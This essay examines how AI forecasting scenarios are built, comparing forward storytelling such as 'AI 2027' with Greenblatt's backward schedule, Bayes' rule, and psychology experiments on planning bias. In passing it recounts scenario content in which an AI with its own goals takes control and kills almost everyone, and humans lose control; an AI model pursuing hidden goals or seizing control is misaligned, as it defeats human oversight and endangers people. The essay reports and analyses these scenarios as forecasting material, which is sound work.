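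It is less clear that setbacks dominate for AI than for a shed. A story that always chooses the most likely step will leave out wars, but it will also leave out new research ideas, and with them some of the progress that makes AGI possible. Harms's view is still more plausible for a story set only two or three years ahead, because a breakthrough can't save much time over so short a period. "AI 2027" also includes technical breakthroughs by design, so most of the surprises it leaves out are probably of other kinds.

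Harms's own month-by-month alternative shows that a single shock may change the date in a story only slightly. It includes a decent chance of at least a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027, with supply chain disruption slowing AI development afterward. Even so, Harms's most likely date for humans losing control was only 2028, compared with late 2027 in the scenario. Harms put the median at around 2030 or 2031. Moving from 2028 to the median would take several delays, or one much longer than this blockade causes.

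When each step in a scenario depends on the one before, an early surprise changes all the later steps. One reader raised this in a LessWrong reply to the MIRI essay, asking whether the whole timeline would fall apart if something due in the middle of 2026 happened at the beginning of the year. Another answered that the timeline was not robust to unexpected breakthroughs or setbacks, and that this was one reason not to treat a forecast as a plan.

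### Drawing surprises at random

One remedy is to choose each step at random, in proportion to its probability. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, contrasts this with greedy search, which picks the most likely word at each step. Sentences built by drawing each word at random from the model's probabilities follow exactly the model's distribution over whole sentences. Greedy search doesn't guarantee this and may not even find the most likely sentence.

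A scenario writer could do the same by rolling a ten-sided die for each year. With the constant 20% hazard, AGI arrives the first time the die shows a 1 or a 2. If the writer produced many stories this way, about 20% would have AGI in the first year and 16% in the second, and about 11% would still not have it after ten years. The median across the stories would correctly fall in the fourth year. Monthly steps would work equally well if the writer converted the yearly hazard to a monthly one.

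But only the whole collection of stories has the right distribution, and a published scenario is usually one story. A single story drawn at random might put AGI in the first year or the fifteenth, and it might not contain a surprise. With Lifland's 3% monthly chance of an extreme event, 48% of the two-year stories would have no such event, 36% would have one, and 16% would have more than one.

Strange events can also make a scenario less credible to readers. Lifland told AXRP that including a very strange event gives critics something to attack, since that exact event will probably not happen. Harms saw the same difficulty. A few odd, important events would make the story more like the real future in general, but each would be unlikely. An author can explain this in a note, but a reader who thinks an invasion absurd may stop taking the rest of the story seriously.

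Tabletop exercises are a less mechanical source of surprises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, of which the group has run more than 30 versions. No two runs are the same, though cyberattacks always occur. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a third world war. "AI 2027" draws on more than a dozen of these exercises.

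The games can show a writer which events a smooth story leaves out, but they are poor evidence of how often those events happen. Players may start a war to make the game more interesting, or avoid one because they know each other. The games also begin in April 2027 of the scenario, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so they are useful for the story of takeoff but can't correct the estimate of when the coder arrives.

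### Choosing the outcome first

The other remedy is to settle the large questions before the details. In the LessWrong thread, Lifland explained that the team did this for technical progress by assuming that some algorithmic improvements would probably come before the superhuman coder, then picking the ones that seemed most likely. If they had instead asked every month whether each possible improvement had happened, the answer might always have been no.

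Suppose there are ten improvements researchers might make, and each has a 2% chance of happening in any given month until it does. Over two years, each has a 38% chance of happening, so a writer who considers them one at a time will bet against each and include none. But there is a 99% chance that at least one happens, and the most likely number is four, so a realistic story should include about four of them.

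The commenter who wrote about black and white pixels made the same recommendation with an example from physics. Physicists learn almost nothing useful from the most likely position of every particle in a box. They care about quantities such as temperature and pressure, which summarize a huge number of arrangements. A forecaster can likewise choose a quantity that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, and find its most likely value.

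*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) tries a version of this on computer-generated text. Larger models and further training do not seem to keep the most likely output from being useless, so the paper fixes the length, which rules out an empty output, and searches for the most likely text of exactly that length. This search takes much more computation, though, and the paper limits it to 12 tokens. Nobody can search all possible histories of the next three years this way, so a scenario writer has to rely on judgment for the details.

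The specific details remain easy to dispute. "AI 2027" includes neuralese recurrence among its improvements, which lets an AI pass its internal states back to itself instead of reasoning in written words. Harms thought making this efficient in training would take a breakthrough, and called it a point of major uncertainty. That is a reasonable criticism of the detail, but a much weaker one of the assumption that some important improvement would come in time.

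The date can be one of the outcomes that a writer settles first. In the four-stage example, a writer who wants a story at the median would start with a total of 3.8 years and divide it among the stages. The most likely division is equal, at 0.96 years each. That is nearly twice the most likely duration of a stage considered alone but only a little longer than the stage's median, so no part of the story would look especially slow. A writer who prefers the modal date would start with 3.5 years and give each stage about 0.88.

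To do this, the writer needs a probability distribution over arrival dates before starting the story. The story then illustrates a date that came from somewhere else, and how easily its steps fit together is not further evidence for that date. The writer is also partly working backward from the date.

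## Writing forward from the present, and working backward from a date

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, treated it as settled while writing a history of 2023, and continued year by year to 2026. He was trying to avoid choosing a rough ending and arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do, because real events happen in order and nobody arranges them to entertain readers or win an argument. Other forecasters have fixed a date or an ending first and then worked out how the world would get there.

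### How Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story

Kokotajlo's story began as a draft at the Vignettes Workshop, a remote event run by AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast the future of AI. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he recalled that someone started a timer and everybody wrote. Some people, including him, wrote a timeline of dated events starting from the present, while many others wrote fiction, such as a day in someone's life in 2035. He guesses that he spent half his working time for two months turning his draft into a blog post. "AI 2027" took about five people more than half a year of full-time work.

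In 2021 Kokotajlo was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit that wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. He thought that writing out a concrete example could change the writer's view of how plausible a possibility was. He also thought stories would complement most serious discussion of AI, which used abstractions such as whether one AI project or several would dominate. People had found the researcher Paul Christiano's "tales of doom" helpful, although these had no dates or numbers. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had asked for a trajectory that gave the size of the world economy in every year until AI began improving itself explosively. He said he couldn't write a consistent one himself, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

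Kokotajlo found it hard too. He had to make up a lot to get enough detail, and several times he kept something that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce their own equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

He posted the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username kokotajlod, as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The subtitle, which he later dropped, doesn't fit the method well. He said he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible, and that standard is closer to a mode than a median. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had tried to guess a plausible continuation for each year. A median requires an order,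 such as from early to late, and whole histories don't have one. Perhaps he meant that progress in the story was about as fast as his median forecast. But the method doesn't guarantee that, since adding up the most likely duration of each step can give a date well before the median.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was about 2029, so at one chapter per year the story would have needed roughly three more chapters to get there. He planned to continue until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he never published anything past 2026. When he and his colleagues announced "AI 2027", he explained that he had "chickened out". Because the 2021 story gives no arrival date, its many correct predictions are only indirect evidence that writing forward gives good dates for AGI.

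"AI 2027" continued the method past that point. The team started with the end of 2024, then wrote 2025 and 2026. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to play war games. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own scenario and borrowed ideas from the games. In early 2025, the blogger L Rudolf L published another forward narrative, "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", in instalments, each starting where the last ended.

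### What writing in order reveals, and what it leaves out

The arrival date in a forward story comes out of the story itself, as the first year whose description includes AGI. In principle the writer doesn't need a date in mind beforehand, although "AI 2027" was written with one in mind.

Kokotajlo says the main benefit of writing forward is that it raises questions nobody has asked yet. In 2021 he started with models that predicted text and asked what the obvious next step would be. This led him to models that generate text, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to groups of models that check each other's work. Once his story had millions of people talking to chatbots, he had to consider what the chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to give a dull official answer, and that customers would then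 demand more personality. He told jasmi.news that he wouldn't have thought about any of this without going year by year.

He gave two later examples. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realized that companies a few months behind the leader would have a new reason to demand safety rules, which would slow the leader down. In a war game for "AI 2027", players had their superhuman AI researchers build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty more credible. But the president also used the machine to test officials' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

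A forecaster who started with "AGI in 2027" and asked what it required would probably not have thought of the lie detector, because AGI doesn't require one. Writing forward makes side effects like this easier to find. They can also affect the date, since a treaty that both sides can verify might delay superintelligence by years.

Kokotajlo also thinks that writing a story tests whether a possibility makes sense. He told Collier that sometimes every step of an apparently crazy future turns out to be reasonable, and sometimes the writer finds plot holes and can't fix them. A plot hole is useful evidence, because a future that contradicts itself can't happen. Finding every step reasonable is weaker evidence, because a story can be improbable as a whole even if each step is likely.

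A forward story also leaves out what would have followed from the choices its author rejected. An early draft of "AI 2027" had SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, become law. The governor vetoed the bill before publication, in time for a correction, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation. "AI 2027" also had to include a winner of the 2028 presidential election. Its authors picked JD Vance, though they were not at all confident that he would even run. Some later events in a forward story depend on guesses like these, and a reader can't tell from the story how much other guesses would have changed it.

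### Working backward

John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed a method he called backcasting in 1982 and developed it in a 1990 paper. The analyst describes a desirable future, such as a country that uses half as much energy in 2030, and works back to the present to find out whether that future is physically possible and which policies it would need. Robinson wanted to know how people could reach a future they had chosen, and he did not try to estimate how likely they were to reach it.

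The same procedure can test a prediction. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that would, among other abilities, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt examined that claim in late 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He assumed that the prediction would come true and asked what the preceding months would have to look like.

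He first had to decide what Anthropic was predicting. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, most remote scientific work at any given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be wrong. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge", so he assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%.

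Greenblatt then set the arrival of powerful AI at the start of March 2027 and worked back. His schedule, in the order he wrote it, was roughly this:

| Date | What AI can do inside the leading company | Speed of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Everything in the definition of powerful AI | – |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research and development | – |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – |
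| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take a decent engineer many months | 5 times normal |
| June 2026 | Usually completes two-week tasks | Almost 3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually completes one-day tasks | 1.8 times |
| October 2025 | Completes about half of 90-minute tasks | 1.3 times |

Greenblatt based most of this schedule on the milestones of "AI 2027", a story written forward from the present in which powerful AI as he defined it arrives around September 2027. He judged that real progress by October 2025 was about four months behind the story, which takes about 27 months to get from that level of ability to powerful AI. Anthropic's prediction allowed 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027, so he compressed the story's timeline to around 60% of its length. This shortened the gap between a superhuman coder and powerful AI from six months to three and a half.

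Greenblatt compared the result with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The trend suggested a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that the time horizon for real engineering work inside AI companies was about half as long, so AI would be completing half of eight-hour tasks by then. His schedule required AI to reach that level in March 2026, nine months earlier, followed by a tenfold increase by June.

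Progress could beat the trend if AI greatly accelerated AI research before it could do all the engineering. Greenblatt doubted this would happen soon enough, because even making engineers ten times as productive might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster. A major new algorithm could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once every ten years. He was more sympathetic to the argument that the trend was too short to rely on, because AI had barely been able to do this kind of work 18 months before. But even if AI had automated engineering by the end of 2026, he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, because it could take another one to four years to arrive.

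He estimated the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Working backward gave him a list of what would have to happen and in which months. But to judge how likely those events were, he needed trends and the past frequency of breakthroughs, the same information that someone writing forward would use.

### How Bayes' rule connects the two

Let *A* be the arrival of AGI by a certain date and *M* an earlier milestone. The chance that both happen can be calculated from either end:

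P(*M*) × P(*A* given *M*) = P(*A*) × P(*M* given *A*).

Someone writing forward estimates the left side by asking how likely the milestone is and then how likely AGI is to follow. Someone working backward assumes *A* and estimates the last term on the right, the probability that the milestone came first. Dividing both sides by P(*M*) gives Bayes' rule.

The invented forecast from the start of 2027 gave a 28% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2028. Suppose the milestone is AI that can complete month-long engineering projects by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks it has a 42% chance, but a 90% chance in the futures where AGI arrives by the end of 2028. Out of 1,000 possible futures, that gives:

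| | Milestone reached | Milestone missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| No AGI by then | 168 | 552 | 720 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

A forward writer reaches the milestone in 420 of 1,000 futures, and AGI follows in 252 of those, or 60%. A backward writer starts with the 280 futures that have AGI and finds the milestone in 252 of them, or 90%. Both count the same 252 futures, so 42% × 60% equals 28% × 90%.

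Two people can agree about what has to happen before AGI and still disagree about when to expect it. A list of steps that AGI in 2028 would almost certainly require can feel like a reason to expect AGI in 2028 once the first step happens. This confuses the 90% chance of the milestone, given AGI by the end of 2028, with the forecaster's 60% chance of AGI by then, given the milestone. A skeptic who thinks AGI by the end of 2028 has only a 5% chance could accept both the 90% and the forecaster's 42% chance that the milestone comes on time. Of the skeptic's 1,000 futures, 50 would have AGI, and 45 of those would also have the milestone. If the milestone came on time, the skeptic would raise the probability of AGI to only 11% (45 out of 420).

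Working backward is most useful for finding early tests. If the milestone fails to arrive by the end of 2027, the forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 falls from 28% to about 5%, a year before the deadline. Greenblatt wanted to work backward from Anthropic's prediction because the company hadn't published what it expected to see along the way, apart from some forecasts of how much code AI would write. AGI by a given date also can't be more likely than any step it requires. If AGI by 2028 requires a certain data center, and that data center has a 20% chance of being ready, the probability of AGI by 2028 is at most 20%.

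But few steps are strictly required, as Greenblatt's own numbers illustrate. He wrote that if events matched his schedule through June 2026, he might raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to 15%. If powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 only by following that schedule, the chance of being on schedule in June would have to be 6 divided by 15, or 40%. He must have thought it much less likely, since he expected progress over the next year or two to be three or four times slower than the schedule. If he gave it 10%, for example, futures on schedule in June would account for only 1.5 of his 6 percentage points. The other 4.5 would come from futures that were behind schedule in June and then caught up very suddenly.

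These figures are rough, and he said he had thought less about the 15%, but they fit his remark that powerful AI so soon would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough. His schedule assumed fairly smooth progress, so it left out the route he thought most likely to make the prediction come true. A schedule worked backward from a date can leave out other routes to that date, much as a story written forward from the present leaves out the futures its author rejected.

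A schedule worked back from a median date is only a median schedule. If Anthropic gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027, it must have given a substantial chance to earlier dates. Greenblatt thought this implied a chance of more than 25% that it would arrive before October 2026. AI progress falling a month or two behind his schedule would therefore have been weak evidence against the company's view, while falling a year behind would have been strong evidence.

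A forecaster can use the equation as a check by estimating all four numbers separately. Suppose the forward estimates are 42% and 60%, and the backward ones are 10% and 90%. The forward estimates give a 25% chance of both events, but the backward ones give 9%, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. The forecaster needs both a story and a schedule to find this inconsistency.

### Starting from a good ending

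"AI 2027" mostly works forward from the present, but its authors wrote one of its two endings by assuming the outcome. In the story, signs appear that the leading company's AI has goals of its own, and a committee of government officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing China. If they keep racing, the AI eventually takes control and kills almost everyone. The authors thought this ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that for the other ending, they asked what the future would look like "if we condition on success".

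In that ending, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI. It is only a few months ahead of China, so it doesn't have time to make sure the new AI shares its developers' goals, but fortunately the AI does. The United States and China then make a deal, even though China's AI is still pursuing its own goals.

For a while the authors tried to write a less lucky slowdown, one that would still end well if two or three months weren't enough to make the AI safe. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. Lifland thought this was valuable to learn. In the MIRI essay, Harms was harsher about the published version, which he thought contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He called it an exercise in hope, and said that such exercises are good as long as their authors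 label them clearly.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the authors conditioned on success. They could ask which events a good outcome would involve, but they couldn't use the finished ending to estimate how likely a good outcome was. Their trouble writing it was weak evidence that a good outcome was unlikely, at least if safety requires a long pause. A good route could exist even if a few people failed to imagine one in the time available.

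The group later spent about a year on a scenario in which governments do get a long delay. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and considers it plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list, and Kokotajlo also presented it as a proposal in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

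The purpose is close to Robinson's, because the authors describe a future they want and how to reach it. But they also say they worked the plan out step by step, as they did with "AI 2027", so it isn't a purely backward exercise. They chose a policy and then asked what would follow from it. The year 2040 depends on that policy and is not the group's new median. The story's arrival date if governments don't act, 2030, is closer to a forecast.

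### Writing several futures

Both methods usually produce a single scenario, and one remedy is to write several. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that a tree of different scenarios would keep readers from thinking the future was certain. His group ran a contest for scenarios by other people but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

Organizations that advise governments often start by identifying the main uncertainties about the future. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is based mainly on two questions. The first is whether AI that automates research leads quickly to fully autonomous general-purpose agents or whether progress levels off. The second is whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop advanced AI. Each of the report's five scenarios has two possible paths, which gives ten endings. The British government's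 science office, GO-Science, used a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five scenarios.

A set like this includes slow futures that a chain of most likely steps would leave out, and it lets a government check whether a policy would work in more than one future. But if four of ten endings had AGI by 2030, that wouldn't mean a 40% chance of AGI by then, because the writers chose the endings to differ from one another. To get a probability distribution for AGI's arrival date from the set, someone would have to give each branch a probability and a distribution of dates within it.

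## Experiments on planning direction and on the effect of scenarios

In psychology experiments on tasks such as essays and home projects, people who planned backward predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forward. None of these experiments were about AGI, and most of the volunteers were students predicting when they would finish something themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI forecasts.

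### Planning backward from a deadline

*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) describes four experiments with the same basic design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to list the steps of a plan from last to first, list them from first to last, or receive no instruction about the order. All participants then predicted when they would finish.

In the first experiment, 232 students imagined it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. In the second, 136 students imagined a long paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for each day they handed it in early. The other two used real projects with firm deadlines. In the third, 147 students each chose a project due within a month, and in the fourth, 187 people recruited online each chose one due within two weeks. The table shows how long before the deadline participants expected to finish, on average.

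| Task | Planned backward | Planned forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Imagined paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online volunteers' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners left themselves the least spare time in every experiment, though the average effect was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. They didn't expect to spend more hours on the task, so they were probably allowing more time for interruptions and other commitments.

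Only the fourth experiment compared the predictions with when people actually finished. Two weeks later, 125 of the volunteers reported that they had finished. Forward planners in this group had expected to finish 3.9 days before the deadline but finished 2.0 days before it. Backward planners had expected to finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early.

Later predictions explain only about half of that improvement. Backward planners predicted they would finish about 0.6 days later than the average of the other two groups, but they also finished about 0.8 days earlier. Wiese and colleagues credit the predictions because the difference in actual finishing times was not statistically significant, but among these 125 people, the difference in predictions wasn't significant either. Planning backward may also change how people work, as *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on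 Goal Pursuit* reports that it made people more motivated and less pressed for time. Any benefit from finishing earlier wouldn't carry over to AGI forecasts, because an outside forecaster, unlike someone writing a paper, can't work harder to meet the predicted date.

### Why the direction might matter

Wiese and colleagues think that people normally plan by imagining a smooth story that ends in success. Telling the story in reverse interrupts the familiar order, which might help people notice missing steps and possible obstacles. Similarly, people who recall a sequence of events in reverse order are less likely to insert things that usually happen but didn't happen that time.

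The evidence for this explanation is weak. Backward planners expected more difficulty than the others in the two imagined tasks, but not detectably more in the two experiments with real projects. They listed significantly more steps only in the first experiment, which was also the only one where extra steps or new insights statistically explained part of the later predictions. The paper's pooled results look stronger, but the effect sizes it lists for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first. The fourth experiment's averages imply an effect on expected obstacles of about 0.2 standard deviations, not the 0.43 listed.

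Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to whatever number a person considers first. Backward planners began with the deadline, and almost everyone expected to finish before it, so staying close to it would also make their predictions later. Wiese and colleagues couldn't test this, but they doubt it is the whole explanation, because people wrote out an entire plan between thinking about the deadline and making a prediction.

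For AGI, the two explanations can predict opposite effects. Ryan Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, which was much earlier than he expected it to arrive. If working backward reveals obstacles, this should have made his forecast later, but if it anchors people to the starting date, it should have made his forecast earlier. In the experiments, the starting date was later than people expected to finish, so both explanations predicted later estimates. The experiments are therefore evidence that working backward gives later dates for tasks with a deadline that people expect to beat, but not for tasks in general.

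### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy, in its original sense, is a specific form of optimism, the belief that your own project will go as planned even though you know that most similar projects have run late. In the standard demonstration, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict, as accurately as they could, when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. Only 30% of the students met their own prediction.

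That result alone doesn't prove a psychological bias. If the students gave their most likely date, and delays have a long tail, most of them should finish late even if they understood their chances perfectly. In the lognormal example with a sigma of 0.6, the chance of finishing by the most likely date was 27%, close to the students' 30%. But the students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then. Honestly giving a most likely date in the first prediction can't explain why so many missed the worst-case date.

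In the next experiment, Buehler and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, which makes the results even harder to explain that way. Students were on average 74% sure of finishing a school project by the date they predicted, but 37% of them did. For other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, they were 70% sure and 43% finished on time. Someone who knowingly reported a most likely date would have given a much lower probability of meeting it. AGI forecasters who publish full probability distributions at least make this kind of mistake easier to detect.

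Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a project. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the project, only 3% were about possible problems, and about 7% were about past projects. This focus on plans resembles how Max Harms thought "AI 2027" was written, by imagining one plausible step after another. But the students who finished on time were not detectably more likely to have mentioned the past than those who finished late.

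In the fourth experiment, 123 students had to complete a one-hour computer assignment within one or two weeks. One group first recalled how long before a deadline they usually finished such work. Another group also worked out the corresponding date for this assignment and described a plausible way they might finish then. A control group did neither before predicting when they would finish.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
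|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Applied past work to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

The bias disappeared when people applied their past experience to the new task, but not when they only remembered it. The predictions were still no closer to the truth, because the group now made as many errors in one direction as in the other. Similarly, an AGI forecaster who adds two years to every date from a step-by-step story might stop being too early on average without getting better at judging a particular date.

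The successful method also needs past cases that resemble the present one. Wiese and colleagues point out that using the record of comparable projects has helped reduce overruns in large construction projects, but that a suitable set is often hard to find. For AGI, forecasters disagree about whether the best comparison is an ordinary software project, an earlier technology such as electricity, or the evolution of human intelligence.

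### Writing a pessimistic story as well

If writing one optimistic story makes people overconfident, the obvious remedy is to have them write a pessimistic one too. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested this in several ways. In the first experiment, 81 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about finishing a school assignment due within three weeks. They gave the completion date the story implied, then predicted when they would really finish. The figures below are averages relative to the deadline.

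| Story | Date in the story | Real prediction | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early | 0.5 days late |
| Realistic | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early | 0.3 days early |
| Worst case | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early | 0.1 days early |

The students who described everything going wrong then made about the same prediction as everyone else. Independent raters scored the stories for optimism from 1 to 10, and the "realistic" stories averaged 7.4, much closer to the best-case stories (8.5) than to the worst-case ones (2.7).

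In the second experiment, 109 students described how they would complete an assignment, then imagined that this hadn't happened and described a different course of events, and then repeated this to produce a third. They weren't asked for a worst case. Only the date in the first story helped to explain their final predictions. On average, they predicted finishing 1.8 days early and finished 1.0 day early. The third stories, which the students considered the least plausible, implied finishing 0.9 days early.

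In the third experiment, some students wrote a best-case story and then a worst-case one, others wrote them in reverse order, and a control group wrote nothing. Neither the groups' predictions nor their accuracy differed significantly, so the experiment gave no evidence that writing several scenarios corrects a forecast.

In the fourth experiment, 98 students wrote about sending in their tax returns either four weeks early or on the last possible day, and the researchers told them to make the story either plausible or implausible. Among students given the early date, those who wrote plausible stories predicted finishing about a week sooner than those who wrote implausible ones. Among students given the last day, plausibility made no significant difference, so the problem with the pessimistic stories was not just that they were far-fetched.

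Newby-Clark and colleagues think people ignore bad scenarios because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome whatever goes wrong. That applies less to someone forecasting AGI from outside the AI companies. They contrast their results with a 1978 study in which people imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the next presidential election, and did change their forecasts to match. Most AGI forecasters, like ordinary voters, can't control the outcome they are predicting. The chief executive of an AI company is more like the students, with a stake in the project and some control over when it finishes.

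In 2000, Newby-Clark and colleagues summarized other research on scenarios and accuracy. One study found that writing alternative scenarios made predictions less accurate, and two found no effect. The only improvement they listed came from the computer-assignment experiment, which removed the bias but didn't reduce the average size of the error. The effect on confidence seemed to depend on who wrote the scenarios. People tended to become less confident after writing their own alternative scenarios, but more confident after reading the researchers' scenarios. If the same is true for AI, people who write scenarios might become less certain while their readers become more certain.

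### What detail does to probabilities and dates

Adding an event to a story makes it less probable but can make it more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported a test of this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

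Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events is called the conjunction fallacy. Each of these forecasters saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked an invasion followed by a suspension above a suspension alone. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause the first group hadn't considered, but then the first group's estimate was too low, because it should have covered every way a suspension could happen. Whichever group made the mistake, people who use scenarios professionally gave more than three times the probability to an outcome when it came with an explanation.

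Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. On average, one group gave such a flood a 2.2% chance, but another group gave a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* applies these findings to futurists and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. Their average answer to the second question was 45%. Other students were asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart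 attack, and their average answer was 59%. The first group probably started from a similar figure and didn't reduce it enough.

Readers could make the same error with the invented forecast in the previous section. In that forecast, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if AI can complete month-long engineering projects by the end of 2027, but the chance that both happen is only 25%. A reader who has just read a convincing story about those projects may think mainly about the 60%.

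When Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, rather than what percentage, the share making the error fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Counting imagined futures, as in the earlier table of 1,000 futures, should help for the same reason, because it makes it obvious that the futures with both a milestone and AGI are among the futures with AGI.

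The effect of detail on dates is less consistent. Some researchers have found that people predict longer times after breaking a task into parts, presumably because they remember work they would otherwise have forgotten. Others have found no benefit, and Buehler and Griffin found in 2003 that a detailed plan can make predictions more optimistic. According to Wiese and colleagues, listing the parts seems to help less when they are few or easy, or when the task is far in the future. The experiments in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* suggest that the choice of parts and their order in time also matter. So adding a chapter to an AI scenario could move its date later, because the events in the chapter take time, while also making readers more confident in that date.

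### Imagining that the outcome has already happened

Working backward usually means treating the outcome as certain. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might happen. *The premortem*, an online explainer, points out that the researchers didn't measure whether the reasons were any good.

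Accounts of the result often omit that qualification. The result's best-known use is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. Klein writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that imagining an event as past improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%, but the explainer's account supports only the claim that people list more reasons. Someone working backward from AGI in 2027 would therefore get a longer list of things to look for, some of which might be irrelevant.

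Scenarios can also bias forecasts. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people asked to imagine or explain an event become more convinced it will happen. A forecaster who spends a week working out how AGI could arrive in 2027 may therefore finish with a higher probability than the evidence justifies. The effect isn't always large enough to matter. Greenblatt worked through such a schedule in detail and still gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, perhaps because he compared each step with measured trends.

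*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports experiments in which imagining failure in advance, called a premortem, reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. A forecaster who imagines reaching 2030 without AGI might likewise think of a war or a chip shortage before considering that their model of AI progress was wrong.

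### Predicting from someone else's story

Most people who encounter an AI scenario didn't write it and aren't building AGI, so experiments on predicting other people's work are closer to their situation. In the last experiment by Buehler and colleagues, 123 students predicted when people in the earlier computer-assignment experiment would finish. Each observer saw one person's own prediction, along with that person's plans, past finishing times or both. The people doing the assignment had expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5.

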